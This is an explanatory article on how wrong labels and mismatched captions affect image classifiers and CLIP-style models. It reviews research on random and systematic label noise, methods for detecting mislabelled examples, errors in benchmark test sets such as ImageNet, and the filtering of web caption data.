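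The cross-entropy loss pushes a network to match these proportions. On the MNIST mixture, the average loss is lowest when the network gives the right digit a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%. The right digit still has the highest probability, so the network's answer is correct. But after such training the probabilities are a poor measure of confidence, because even a clear 7 gets only about 11%.

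Each training step averages the corrections from one batch of pictures. Corrections from random labels push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out, while those from correct labels push them the same way. Larger batches should therefore help, and they did on MNIST, with batches of 32 to 256 pictures. Rolnick and colleagues also trained a network with a modified loss that imitated an infinitely large batch, in which the random labels had exactly their average effect. The network's accuracy did not fall as *a* increased, so the harm in that experiment came mainly from chance variation between batches.

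### How many correct labels are enough?

When the right class is only slightly more common than the others, a network needs many examples to detect the difference. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when *a* was 10, and about 10,000 when it was 50.

A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If there are *a* random labels for each correct one, the gap between the probabilities of the right class and a wrong one is 1/(1 + *a*). With *K* classes and *m* labels of similar pictures, the observed gap varies by chance by about √(2/(*Km*)). To keep the gap equally clear as *a* rises, *m* has to grow in proportion to (1 + *a*)², so the number of correct labels, *m*/(1 + *a*), grows in proportion to 1 + *a*. Going from 10 to 50 random labels per correct one should therefore take 4.6 times as many correct labels and 21 times as many labels overall.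 The actual factors were 5 and 23, with the total rising from 22,000 labels to 510,000.

A classifier therefore needs much more training data to tolerate random labels. Rolnick and colleagues note that clean labels always work better than the same number of noisy ones.

### Flipped labels in a galaxy survey

Few real datasets have ten wrong labels for each right one. *DeepShadows*, by Tanoglidis, Ćiprijanović and Drlica-Wagner (2020), covers a more ordinary case from astronomy. They trained a network to distinguish very faint galaxies from artifacts, such as stray light around a bright star, using 30,000 pictures, half of them galaxies. To see how much labelling mistakes might matter, they flipped the labels of randomly chosen training pictures and trained the network again.

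| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Share of galaxies found | Share of detections that were galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 1% | 91.8% | 94.5% | 89.9% |
| 5% | 91.4% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| 33% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Flipping up to 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 1 point. With no labels flipped, accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 92.0% across six other random splits of the data into training and test pictures, so the losses from flipping 1% and 5% of the labels are no larger than ordinary variation. Flipping a third of the labels had a noticeable effect, but correct labels were still twice as common as wrong ones.

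With 10% of the labels flipped, the network missed more galaxies but made fewer false detections. These effects partly cancelled out, so accuracy alone doesn't show the change. An astronomer who wants a complete catalogue would care about the missed galaxies. Part of the change in detections may be chance, since the share of galaxies found also varied by several percentage points between the six divisions.

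Flipping labels in only one direction, from galaxy to artifact or the reverse, gave similar results. Tanoglidis and colleagues point out that they flipped labels at random, whereas a person is more likely to mislabel a galaxy that is especially faint or compact. Some of the test labels were also wrong. Several "artifacts" that the network confidently classified as galaxies looked like real galaxies on inspection, so the true accuracy may differ slightly from the figures in the table.

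### Confusing one class with another

Random errors are spread evenly across all the wrong classes. If annotators keep confusing the same two dog breeds, the errors all go to one wrong class, so a much smaller share of errors is enough to make the wrong label the most common one.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated when this happens. Suppose a share *ε* of a class's labels are wrong, and the errors fall evenly on *s* other classes. The right class keeps 1 − *ε* of the labels and each of the *s* classes gets *ε*/*s*, so the right class stays ahead as long as

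$$1-\varepsilon>\frac{\varepsilon}{s},\quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon<\frac{s}{s+1}$$

With ten classes and evenly distributed errors, *s* is 9 and the tipping point is 90%, just above the 89.1% wrong labels in the most extreme MNIST mixture in the 2017 study. If all the errors go to one class, the tipping point is 50%, however many classes there are. For example, if 55% of the huskies in a dataset are labeled "malamute", adding more pictures with the same errors will only increase the network's confidence that a husky is a malamute.

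Rolnick and colleagues found similar results when they made the wrong labels favour certain digits. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one on MNIST and gradually increased the share of the most common wrong class. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly distributed errors until that class was nearly as common as the right one. Errors favouring easily confused digits did slightly less harm than those favouring arbitrary digits.

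### Errors that depend on the picture

Both calculations assume that every picture in a class is equally likely to have a wrong label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of clocks, and annotators labelled all 100 of the brass ones "barometer". Only 10% of the clock labels are wrong, far below any tipping point. But a network that can tell brass clocks from others will learn to label them "barometer", because all the brass clocks it was trained on have that label.

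Oyen and colleagues tested label errors that depend on the example, using a small network and artificial data made up of points on a plane. The most harmful pattern gave the clearest examples of a class the label of the class most similar to it. This reduced accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Errors on ambiguous examples, near the border between two classes, did less harm. The researchers conclude that any test in which errors don't depend on the picture is too optimistic.

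*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) compares four kinds of error on real pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing in ten classes:

- Uniform errors fall on all the wrong classes equally.
- Class-dependent errors follow the confusions that a trained network makes between classes.
- Locally concentrated errors affect whole groups of similar pictures.
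- Picture-dependent errors affect the pictures that a trained network found most ambiguous, and give each one the label of the class it resembles.

The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures.

| Wrong labels | Uniform | Class-dependent | Locally concentrated | Picture-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 15% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
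| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

With 35% of the labels wrong, uniform and class-dependent errors barely reduced the network's accuracy, but picture-dependent errors reduced it by 13 points more. At 75%, class-dependent errors did the most harm, as one would expect once many classes have passed their tipping points. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, a network trained with 35% wrong labels reached 52% accuracy with uniform or class-dependent errors, 38% with picture-dependent errors and 31% with locally concentrated errors.

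More training data helped with most kinds of label error, but not with picture-dependent ones. With 35% of labels wrong, training on all of Fashion-MNIST instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% for uniform errors. For picture-dependent errors, accuracy went from 77% to 76%. A larger dataset with the same systematic mistakes also contains more examples of them.

Picture-dependent errors are also harder to notice. Developers usually check a network on labelled pictures they have kept out of training, and those labels tend to contain the same kinds of mistake. In the 35% experiment, the network trained on picture-dependent errors matched 83% of such flawed labels, while the one trained on uniform errors matched 58%. A developer with only the flawed labels would have chosen the first network, even though the second scored 13 points higher on correct labels.

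### Mistakes made by people

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) examined which kind of error people make. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture and one labelled each CIFAR-100 picture. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, are unusual among datasets with real errors because the original labels are available for comparison.

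Wei and colleagues trained the same network on the original labels, on the workers' labels, and on labels with artificial errors. The artificial errors confused each pair of classes as often as the workers had, but were placed without regard to which pictures the workers had mislabeled. The last column is derived from the differences they report.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, artificial errors |
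|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | (reference) | 92.9% | |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three workers | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original | (reference) | 76.7% | |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

When human workers mislabelled 9% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, accuracy fell by about 5 points. Artificial errors that confused the same classes in the same way lowered it by less than 1 point. Much of the loss therefore depended on which pictures the workers mislabelled. To check this, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar pictures. The pattern of errors differed between the groups by far more than chance would explain.

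The 40% figure for CIFAR-10 overstates how often people mislabel images, because the researchers chose a wrong label for that set whenever at least one of the three workers had given one. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time. The pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so people would probably make fewer mistakes with larger photographs.

On CIFAR-100, human and artificial errors did almost equal damage, about 20 points each. The dataset has only 500 training pictures per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so a shortage of correct labels may have mattered more than which pictures were mislabeled. Some classes, such as streetcars, pine trees and shrews, had also passed their tipping point, because the label workers gave most often was wrong.

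Some of these errors are debatable. CIFAR-100 has several pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labeled "flatfish" but which workers often labeled "man". Training on "man" lowers the measured accuracy, even though that label is also correct for these pictures.

Other collections have comparable error rates. Wei and colleagues list estimates of 38% for Clothing1M, a set of clothing pictures from the web, and 20% for Food-101N, a set of food pictures. These estimates come from small verified samples. Most of the pictures have no verified label, so nobody can train the same network on a fully corrected version and measure how much the errors reduce its accuracy.

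### Networks that memorise random labels

An earlier finding seems to contradict the claim that networks are robust to random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks. A small version of the Inception network learned to reproduce all the random labels of its training pictures. It was right on 9.8% of new pictures, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.8% when it was trained on the true labels with the same settings. On ImageNet, a larger version reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

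The two studies used different mixtures of right and wrong labels. When every label is random, the right class is no more common than any other, so a network can lower its loss only by memorising individual pictures. In the 2017 mixtures, the right class was always slightly more common than any other. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks with only some of the labels corrupted. These networks still fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, but their accuracy on new pictures declined gradually as more labels were corrupted, and fell to the level of guessing only when all the labels were random. A network can therefore learn the real pattern and memorise the exceptions at the same time.

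*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. Learning a feature that many clocks share, such as a round dial, lowers the loss on all of them at once, while memorising one clock with the label "taxi" lowers the loss on a single picture and so has less influence on the early training steps.

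Mathematical analysis shows a similar order in deep linear networks, simplified networks whose output is a linear function of the input. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first. Random errors produce only weak correlations, which the network learns late in training. Ordinary classifiers are not linear, so the result applies to them only by analogy, although experiments support the analogy.

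How robust a network appears depends on when its training stops. Szczecina and colleagues usually stopped after ten passes through the data. When they continued to 100, the accuracy of networks trained from scratch on noisy labels peaked and then fell rapidly as the networks fitted the wrong labels. Stopping early may help less when the errors are human. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised human workers' wrong labels more readily than artificial ones, probably because the workers often mislabelled pictures that looked like the wrong class.

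Reusing pictures does not explain Rolnick and colleagues' findings. They mostly reused the same pictures, so each one appeared with several conflicting labels. No network can fit them all, which might also have made memorisation harder. But when they gave the random labels to new MNIST pictures instead, the results were almost identical.

It is less clear why networks that could memorise everything do well on new pictures when the labels are true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, because classical theory predicts that a model able to fit meaningless labels should do badly on new data.

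### Does pretraining help?

Most of these experiments started with untrained networks. Developers today more often adapt a network already trained on other pictures to their task, so the wrong labels affect only the last stage of training.

Szczecina and colleagues compared three starting points for a CIFAR-10 classifier: an untrained network, a network trained on ImageNet, and a network trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures with a method called SimCLR. SimCLR uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot affect this stage of training. It makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and changing the colours, and trains the network to match them, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions.

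| Wrong labels | Untrained | ImageNet | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Both kinds of pretraining helped at every rate of label errors. ImageNet pretraining's advantage over starting with an untrained network was 14.5 points when 60% of the labels were wrong and 6 points when 80% were wrong, where results varied by about 7 points between runs. Szczecina and colleagues write that ImageNet pretraining has little or no advantage when there are many errors, but this fits only the 80% result. SimCLR's advantage over ImageNet pretraining was small at error rates up to 60%.

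These errors were uniform, the easiest kind. On the workers' labels from CIFAR-10N, SimCLR raised accuracy from 81.1% to 85.5% with about 10% errors, and from 72.7% to 78.7% with about 40%. It also added 5.4 points with perfect labels, so most of these gains of 4 to 6 points seem to be a general benefit of pretraining, which gave little additional protection against human mistakes. With 40% uniform errors, the gain was almost 10 points, but the SimCLR stage was shorter in the tests with human errors, which may account for some of the difference.

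Pretraining may also change which errors matter most. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) tests pretrained models that mark out buildings and other areas in pictures of the Earth's surface. An earlier study of networks trained from scratch had found that shifted outlines were the most harmful kind of label error. With pretrained models, they were the least harmful on all nine datasets. Pretraining may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the newer study, unlike the earlier one, gave every kind of error the same overall severity.

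Zero-shot classification with CLIP avoids the problem, but many users adapt CLIP with labelled pictures to make it more accurate. One way is prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial words in the class descriptions, much as Defense-Prefix does. In *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), ordinary prompt tuning with 20% wrong labels reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best of several methods designed for noisy labels reached 84.7%. Even with a model pretrained on a huge collection, the choice of tuning method can therefore change accuracy by more than 10 points when some labels are wrong. Zero-shot classification was moderately accurate on all the datasets in that study, but the noise-resistant methods did better.

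## Can wrong labels be found or corrected for?

Few developers can check a million labels by hand. Instead, they can adjust training so that wrong labels do less harm, or use a program to find the labels most likely to be wrong. Three families of methods do this, and they work better on random errors than on the mistakes people make.

### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, the training loss can allow for it. Let *T<sub>ij</sub>* be the probability that a picture of class *i* has the label *j*, and let *p<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) be the probability that the network gives to class *i* for picture *x*. Multiplying the two and adding up over the classes gives the probability of seeing label *j*, and the corrected loss is the negative logarithm of that:

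$$\ell(x,j)=-\log\sum_i p_i(x)\,T_{ij}$$

Suppose that 55% of the huskies in a dataset have the label "malamute", and 5% of the malamutes have the label "husky":

| | Label "husky" | Label "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Real husky | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Real malamute | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With the ordinary loss, the network learns to give a husky 45% for "husky" and 55% for "malamute", so it wrongly answers "malamute". With the corrected loss, it can match those proportions only by giving "husky" 100%, because 1 × 0.45 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.45. The correction also reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a wrong label. If the network gives a mislabelled husky 90% for "husky", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.3, while the corrected loss is −ln(0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 0.53.

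In practice, the developer has to estimate the matrix, for instance from a sample of checked labels. *Learning Image Labels On-the-Fly for Training Robust Classification Models* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a version by Tanno and colleagues that learns the matrix together with the classifier.

The formula assumes that errors depend only on the true class, so it cannot help with the brass clocks that annotators always labelled "barometer". If these are a tenth of all clocks, even a perfect matrix gives every clock the same 10% chance of that label, and the network can still lower its loss by classifying the brass ones as barometers. Wei and colleagues found that workers' errors vary widely between groups of similar pictures, which suggests that the problem is common.

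Other methods change the loss without estimating a matrix. One of them, SCE, adds a reversed version of the cross-entropy loss. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) lists SCE among the methods that make wrong labels harder to memorise.

### Trusting examples with a low loss

Networks learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a mislabelled picture tends to have a high loss early in training. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, explain how a method called Co-teaching uses this:

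1. Two networks train at the same time on the same batches.
2. Each network calculates its loss for every example in the batch.
3. Each network then learns only from the examples on which the other had the lowest losses.

DivideMix also uses two networks, but it selects examples after each pass through the data. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the losses to determine how many examples to trust. It then trains on the rejected pictures without their labels.

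Both methods treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, but a correctly labelled picture can also have a high loss because it is hard to classify. In an invented example, an ordinary clock wrongly labelled "taxi" gets 1% for "taxi" and 90% for "clock", which gives a loss of 4.6. A correctly labelled clock in the shape of a cat gets 5% for "clock" and less for every other class, which gives a loss of 3.0. A strict selection would reject both pictures, although the network could learn more from the cat-shaped clock than from another ordinary one. Both methods would also treat the "barometer" labels on the brass clocks as correct, because those labels agree with each other and their losses soon become low.

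Comparing the label with its strongest rival helps with the cat-shaped clock. Pickler and colleagues average each picture's probabilities over the whole of training and calculate

$$S=\max_{k\neq y}\log\bar p_k-\log\bar p_y$$

where *y* is the given label. If the figures in the example are averages, the score for the "taxi" label is ln 0.90 − ln 0.01, or 4.5. If the strongest rival for the cat-shaped clock has 4%, its score is ln 0.04 − ln 0.05, or −0.2, so the method would leave it alone. It would still flag a hard picture that the network confidently mistakes for something else.

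### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each label with predictions from a network that has not trained on that label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used it as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts. For each part, train a network on the others and record its probabilities for the pictures left out.
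2. For each class *j*, set a threshold equal to the average probability of *j* among the *n<sub>j</sub>* pictures with that label:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\,\text{labelled}\,j}p_j(x)$$

3. If a picture has a different label but its probability for *j* reaches *t<sub>j</sub>*, count it as a probable *j*. If it reaches several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag that number of pictures, starting with those whose label has the least support compared with its strongest rival.

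Separate thresholds account for some classes being easier for the network to recognize than others. Suppose the average probability, used as the threshold, is 90% for "clock" and 60% for "barometer". A picture labeled "clock" with a 65% probability for "barometer" counts as a probable barometer. A picture labeled "barometer" with a 65% probability for "clock" does not count as a probable clock, because the network usually gives clocks a much higher probability.

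Like loss correction, confident learning assumes that label errors depend only on the true class. It also fails when the network is confidently wrong about a hard picture. Northcutt and colleagues give two examples of correctly labeled pictures that it flagged as mislabeled: a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and an airplane photographed from inside the cockpit.

### How many real errors do they find?

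Pickler and colleagues had each method flag exactly as many labels in a dataset as were wrong. The table shows the share of wrong labels that each method missed. "Final loss" is the score that Co-teaching uses, and "averaged margin" is the score *S* above. The confident learning column is for a version that sets a separate number of flags for each class.

| Dataset and errors | Wrong labels | Final loss | Confident learning | Averaged margin |
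|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated, uniform | 20% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated, uniform | 50% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated, one wrong class each | 20% | 13.3% | 33.1% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9% | 33.9% | 37.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three workers | 40% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, real | 38% | 32.3% | 38.4% | 28.4% |
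| Food-101N, real | 19% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 35.1% |

Because the number of flags equals the number of errors, these figures are also the share of flagged labels that were correct, which was more than a third for the averaged margin on Food-101N. The methods are still far better than chance, since flagging labels at random would miss 62% of the errors in Clothing1M and 81% of those in Food-101N. But correcting every label that the averaged margin flagged in Clothing1M would still leave about 11% of the dataset's labels wrong.

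Confident learning might do badly here because it normally sets the number of labels to flag. When Pickler and colleagues used that number, the averaged margin still missed fewer errors on every dataset with real noise. Their benchmark measures only detection, not how accurate a classifier would be after training on the cleaned data.

These networks also learned only from the dataset in question. A strong pretrained model should produce fewer false alarms, because it gets fewer correctly labelled pictures wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) offers some evidence for this from CIFAR-10's test set, where 0.8% of the labels disagree with most people's judgement. Guo added simple classifiers to networks pretrained on ImageNet and looked for pictures that many of these classifiers got wrong. The strictest searches left only 13 to 36 pictures, about half of them mislabelled. Pretrained networks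 and networks trained from scratch gave similar results when they were equally accurate, so the advantage seems to come from accuracy.

There is less evidence on whether the methods improve training when a pretrained model is trained on labels containing human errors. Noise-resistant methods did help in the prompt-tuning experiment described earlier. Szczecina and colleagues tested how well pretraining works without any special method, so their results do not show whether adding one would help.

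### Wrong labels in test sets

A wrong label in a test set doesn't change the model, but it makes the model's score less reliable. Northcutt and colleagues looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets, including six image datasets. They used confident learning to flag suspect labels, then showed each flagged example to five workers on Mechanical Turk, next to typical examples of the given class and of the class the network predicted. The workers could choose either class, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

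| Dataset | Pictures | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | 50 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |

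The average over all ten datasets was 3.3%. In the cleanest sets, most of the flags were false alarms, including 85 of the 100 in MNIST.

These rates leave out any errors that confident learning did not flag. To estimate how many it missed in ImageNet, experts reviewed about 1,900 pictures, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the workers' 5. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true error rate is closer to 20% than to 6%. But in more than half of the unflagged pictures with a problem, the given label was right and another class was also visible. The experts' figures imply a rate of about 9% if only plainly wrong labels are counted.

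### Do corrected labels change which model is best?

Removing the errors from ImageNet barely changed the ranking of 34 models on the dataset as a whole. The ranking changed a lot on the 1,428 pictures for which most workers agreed on a new label. When the corrected labels of these pictures replaced the original ones, NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. NASNet-large matched 19.6% of the wrong labels and 66.3% of the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 82.4% of the corrected ones.

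Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more thoroughly. The way they found the errors may also have contributed to the result. A ResNet-50 network flagged the suspect labels, and the corrected label was always the class it had proposed, which favours models that make similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network flagged the labels and another VGG network came first, although that comparison covers only 18 pictures.

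A later relabelling supports part of their explanation. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators relabelled the validation pictures of 625 ImageNet classes, and Kisel, Volkov and colleagues then compared 13 models. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, was the most accurate overall. But on the 1,894 pictures where the annotators gave a single label that contradicted the original, it came 12th, with 26.8% accuracy, while the generative model InternVL3.5 came first, with 39.0%.

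The same research group has since relabelled the whole validation set. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven annotators drew a box around every object that a person would notice immediately. The group found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. The next table leaves out the pictures that showed none.

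| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP2, giant | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |

The new labels reduced EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from 19 points to 14 and moved both SigLIP2 models ahead of EfficientNetV2. Some of the improvement comes from more lenient scoring, which now counts any class visible in the picture as correct.

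The new labels may also contain mistakes. The annotators could see models' predictions, which may have influenced them. An earlier relabelling called ReaL also covered the full set, and Guo found that the two relabellings agreed for only 86% of the pictures on whether the original label was right.

### Small differences in robustness

The effect of wrong labels on a measured drop in accuracy depends on what the researcher compares. If someone prints a misleading word on ImageNet pictures, the clean and altered versions have the same wrong labels, so most of the effect cancels out. The drop may still look slightly smaller than it is. If 11% of the labels are wrong and the model never matches them, a true drop of 10 points is measured as 8.9 points.

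Wrong labels can distort a comparison between two models. The 1,428 corrected pictures are under 3% of ImageNet's validation set, but correcting them changes the gap between NASNet and ResNet-18 by about 0.8 points. If two very different models are less than a point apart, the labels alone could therefore explain the difference.

Comparisons between test sets can be off by much more, because some sets have more wrong labels than others. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 crops it was given. Half of them come from ImageNet. Guo checked those he could against the new labels and found that 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers, so a perfect classifier would score about 68% on them.

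Test sets built from pictures that classifiers get wrong collect labelling errors, because a wrong label makes a picture look hard. When Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation set, all of them got the same 1,892 pictures wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% were suitable for a hard test, with one labelled object, a correct label, and no model able to name it. People can prevent this buildup of errors by checking the pictures. ImageNet-A also began with pictures that a classifier got wrong, but annotators then chose the clear ones. In a small sample, a single annotator found about 10% of its labels wrong, similar to the rate in ImageNet itself.

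Pictures with several objects have a similar effect. Models score lower on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected in the same way as ImageNet, than on the original. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to ImageNet-V2's larger share of pictures that show more than one class.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the rate of label errors in several other test sets by counting the pictures for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2 agreed with each other but not with the label, then subtracting the rate at which such agreement is wrong on ImageNet. Their estimates were 4.4% for ImageNet-V2, 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch and 1.5% for ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other stylised pictures. They call these lower bounds, which is correct only if the two models make the same mistake no more often on drawings than on photographs.

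Corrected labels can reverse a conclusion about robustness. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on a harder test minus the accuracy predicted from its ordinary ImageNet score. Guo found that correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard raised the average effective robustness of 22 contrastive models from −3.7 points to +2.1. However, two generative VLMs supplied many of the corrections, and they chose partly from classes that a contrastive model had suggested, which may have favoured the models under test. On the half with human corrections, the average stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4.

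## What do wrong captions do to models trained on image and caption pairs?

Contrastive models such as CLIP learn mostly from text that nobody wrote for training. Much of it is alt text, which web pages supply for readers who cannot see a picture. Some alt text describes the picture well, but some is a file name, a slogan or a remark about something else on the page. These accidental errors are numerous but do limited harm. A handful of deliberately false captions can make the model give a wrong answer that an attacker chose, which hundreds of thousands of accidental errors do not do.

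### How common are accidental mismatches?

Nobody knows exactly what share of the pairs in a large collection is mismatched, and estimates depend on what counts as a mismatch. *BiCro* (2023), a paper on correcting mismatched pairs, gives a range of 3% to 20% for Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million pairs gathered automatically from the web. That range comes from the 2018 paper that introduced the collection. *Not All Pairs Align* (2026), a paper on matching pictures with sounds, cites the same 2018 paper for its assumption that about 15% of internet data is mismatched, so the two figures are not independent.

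Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues estimated the share of mismatched pairs in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They searched captions for 4,029 concepts, such as objects and activities, and used an image-tagging program to look for the same concepts in the pictures. In LAION-400M, 5% to 7% of pairs were mismatched, according to both the automatic estimate and a hand check of 200 pairs. The share was higher in YFCC-15M, a set of photographs from Flickr, probably because LAION-400M's makers had already discarded pairs that CLIP scored as a poor match.

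This kind of check finds captions about the wrong subject but misses smaller errors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) distinguish four grades of caption in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*. For a photograph of a brass clock on a kitchen wall, "a taxi at the kerb" is unrelated, "a clock on a church tower" has a major error, and "a silver clock on a kitchen wall" has one wrong detail. A full and correct description gets the top grade. The caption about the silver clock would pass any test that only checks whether the picture shows a clock and the text mentions one.

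### What more data can make up for

The makers of ALIGN, a contrastive model, accepted more errors to get more data. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) describes how they followed the method used to build the Conceptual Captions dataset but skipped most of the cleaning, which gave them 1.8 billion pairs. One of the few text filters they kept removed any alt text shared by more than ten images, since such text is usually computer code or too general to be useful.

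As with random labels, this can work because the wrong captions vary while the right ones mostly agree. Udandarao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the cost. Across ten CLIP models, they found that accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training pairs containing it. If accuracy rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase, and a share *r* of the pairs lose their correct caption, the loss is

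$$b\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{1-r}$$

With *r* at 15%, the loss is 0.07*b*, or 7% of the gain from a tenfold increase in data. A collection about 18% larger would make up for it. This calculation covers only the missing correct captions, not any harm from the wrong ones, so the real loss is probably higher.

Adding more data is an inefficient way to make up for more serious caption errors, because each equal gain in accuracy takes ten times as many pairs. Udandarao and colleagues found that most concepts are rare even in very large collections. A few wrong captions matter more for a concept with 20 pictures than for one with 20 million.

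### Filtering by match score

To clean their data, developers typically remove very short texts, tiny or damaged pictures, duplicates and captions in other languages, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Many also use an existing contrastive model to score how well each caption matches its image, and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. Wang and colleagues call this kind of scoring the predominant method.

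Researchers usually compare filters using DataComp, a test in which everyone chooses a subset of the same pool of image and caption pairs and trains the same CLIP model on it with the same settings. The full pool has 12.8 billion pairs. According to *D3G* (2025), a paper on reducing demographic bias, DataComp originally found that filters based on match scores and on the pictures themselves do well on most tasks.

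A smaller collection can be as good as a larger one, but the benefit depends on the task. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), a model trained on a filtered quarter of DataComp's smallest pool was more accurate on ImageNet than one trained on the whole pool, though their average scores over 38 tasks were almost the same. The filter also used a CLIP-like model, but to estimate how informative each caption was instead of how well it matched its image.

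In 2026, keeping the best-scoring 30% was still a standard baseline. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) compares it with filters written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Only 8.77 million of the smallest pool's 12.8 million pairs could still be downloaded for that experiment, because many links no longer worked. Results from different years may therefore come from rather different data, even when the pool has the same name.

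Match scores have a known bias towards captions that repeat words visible in the picture. They can also hide small errors. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) points out that many filters reduce each pair to a single number, which doesn't show whether every part of the caption fits. Its method swaps individual phrases in a caption and uses the effect to decide which pairs to keep.

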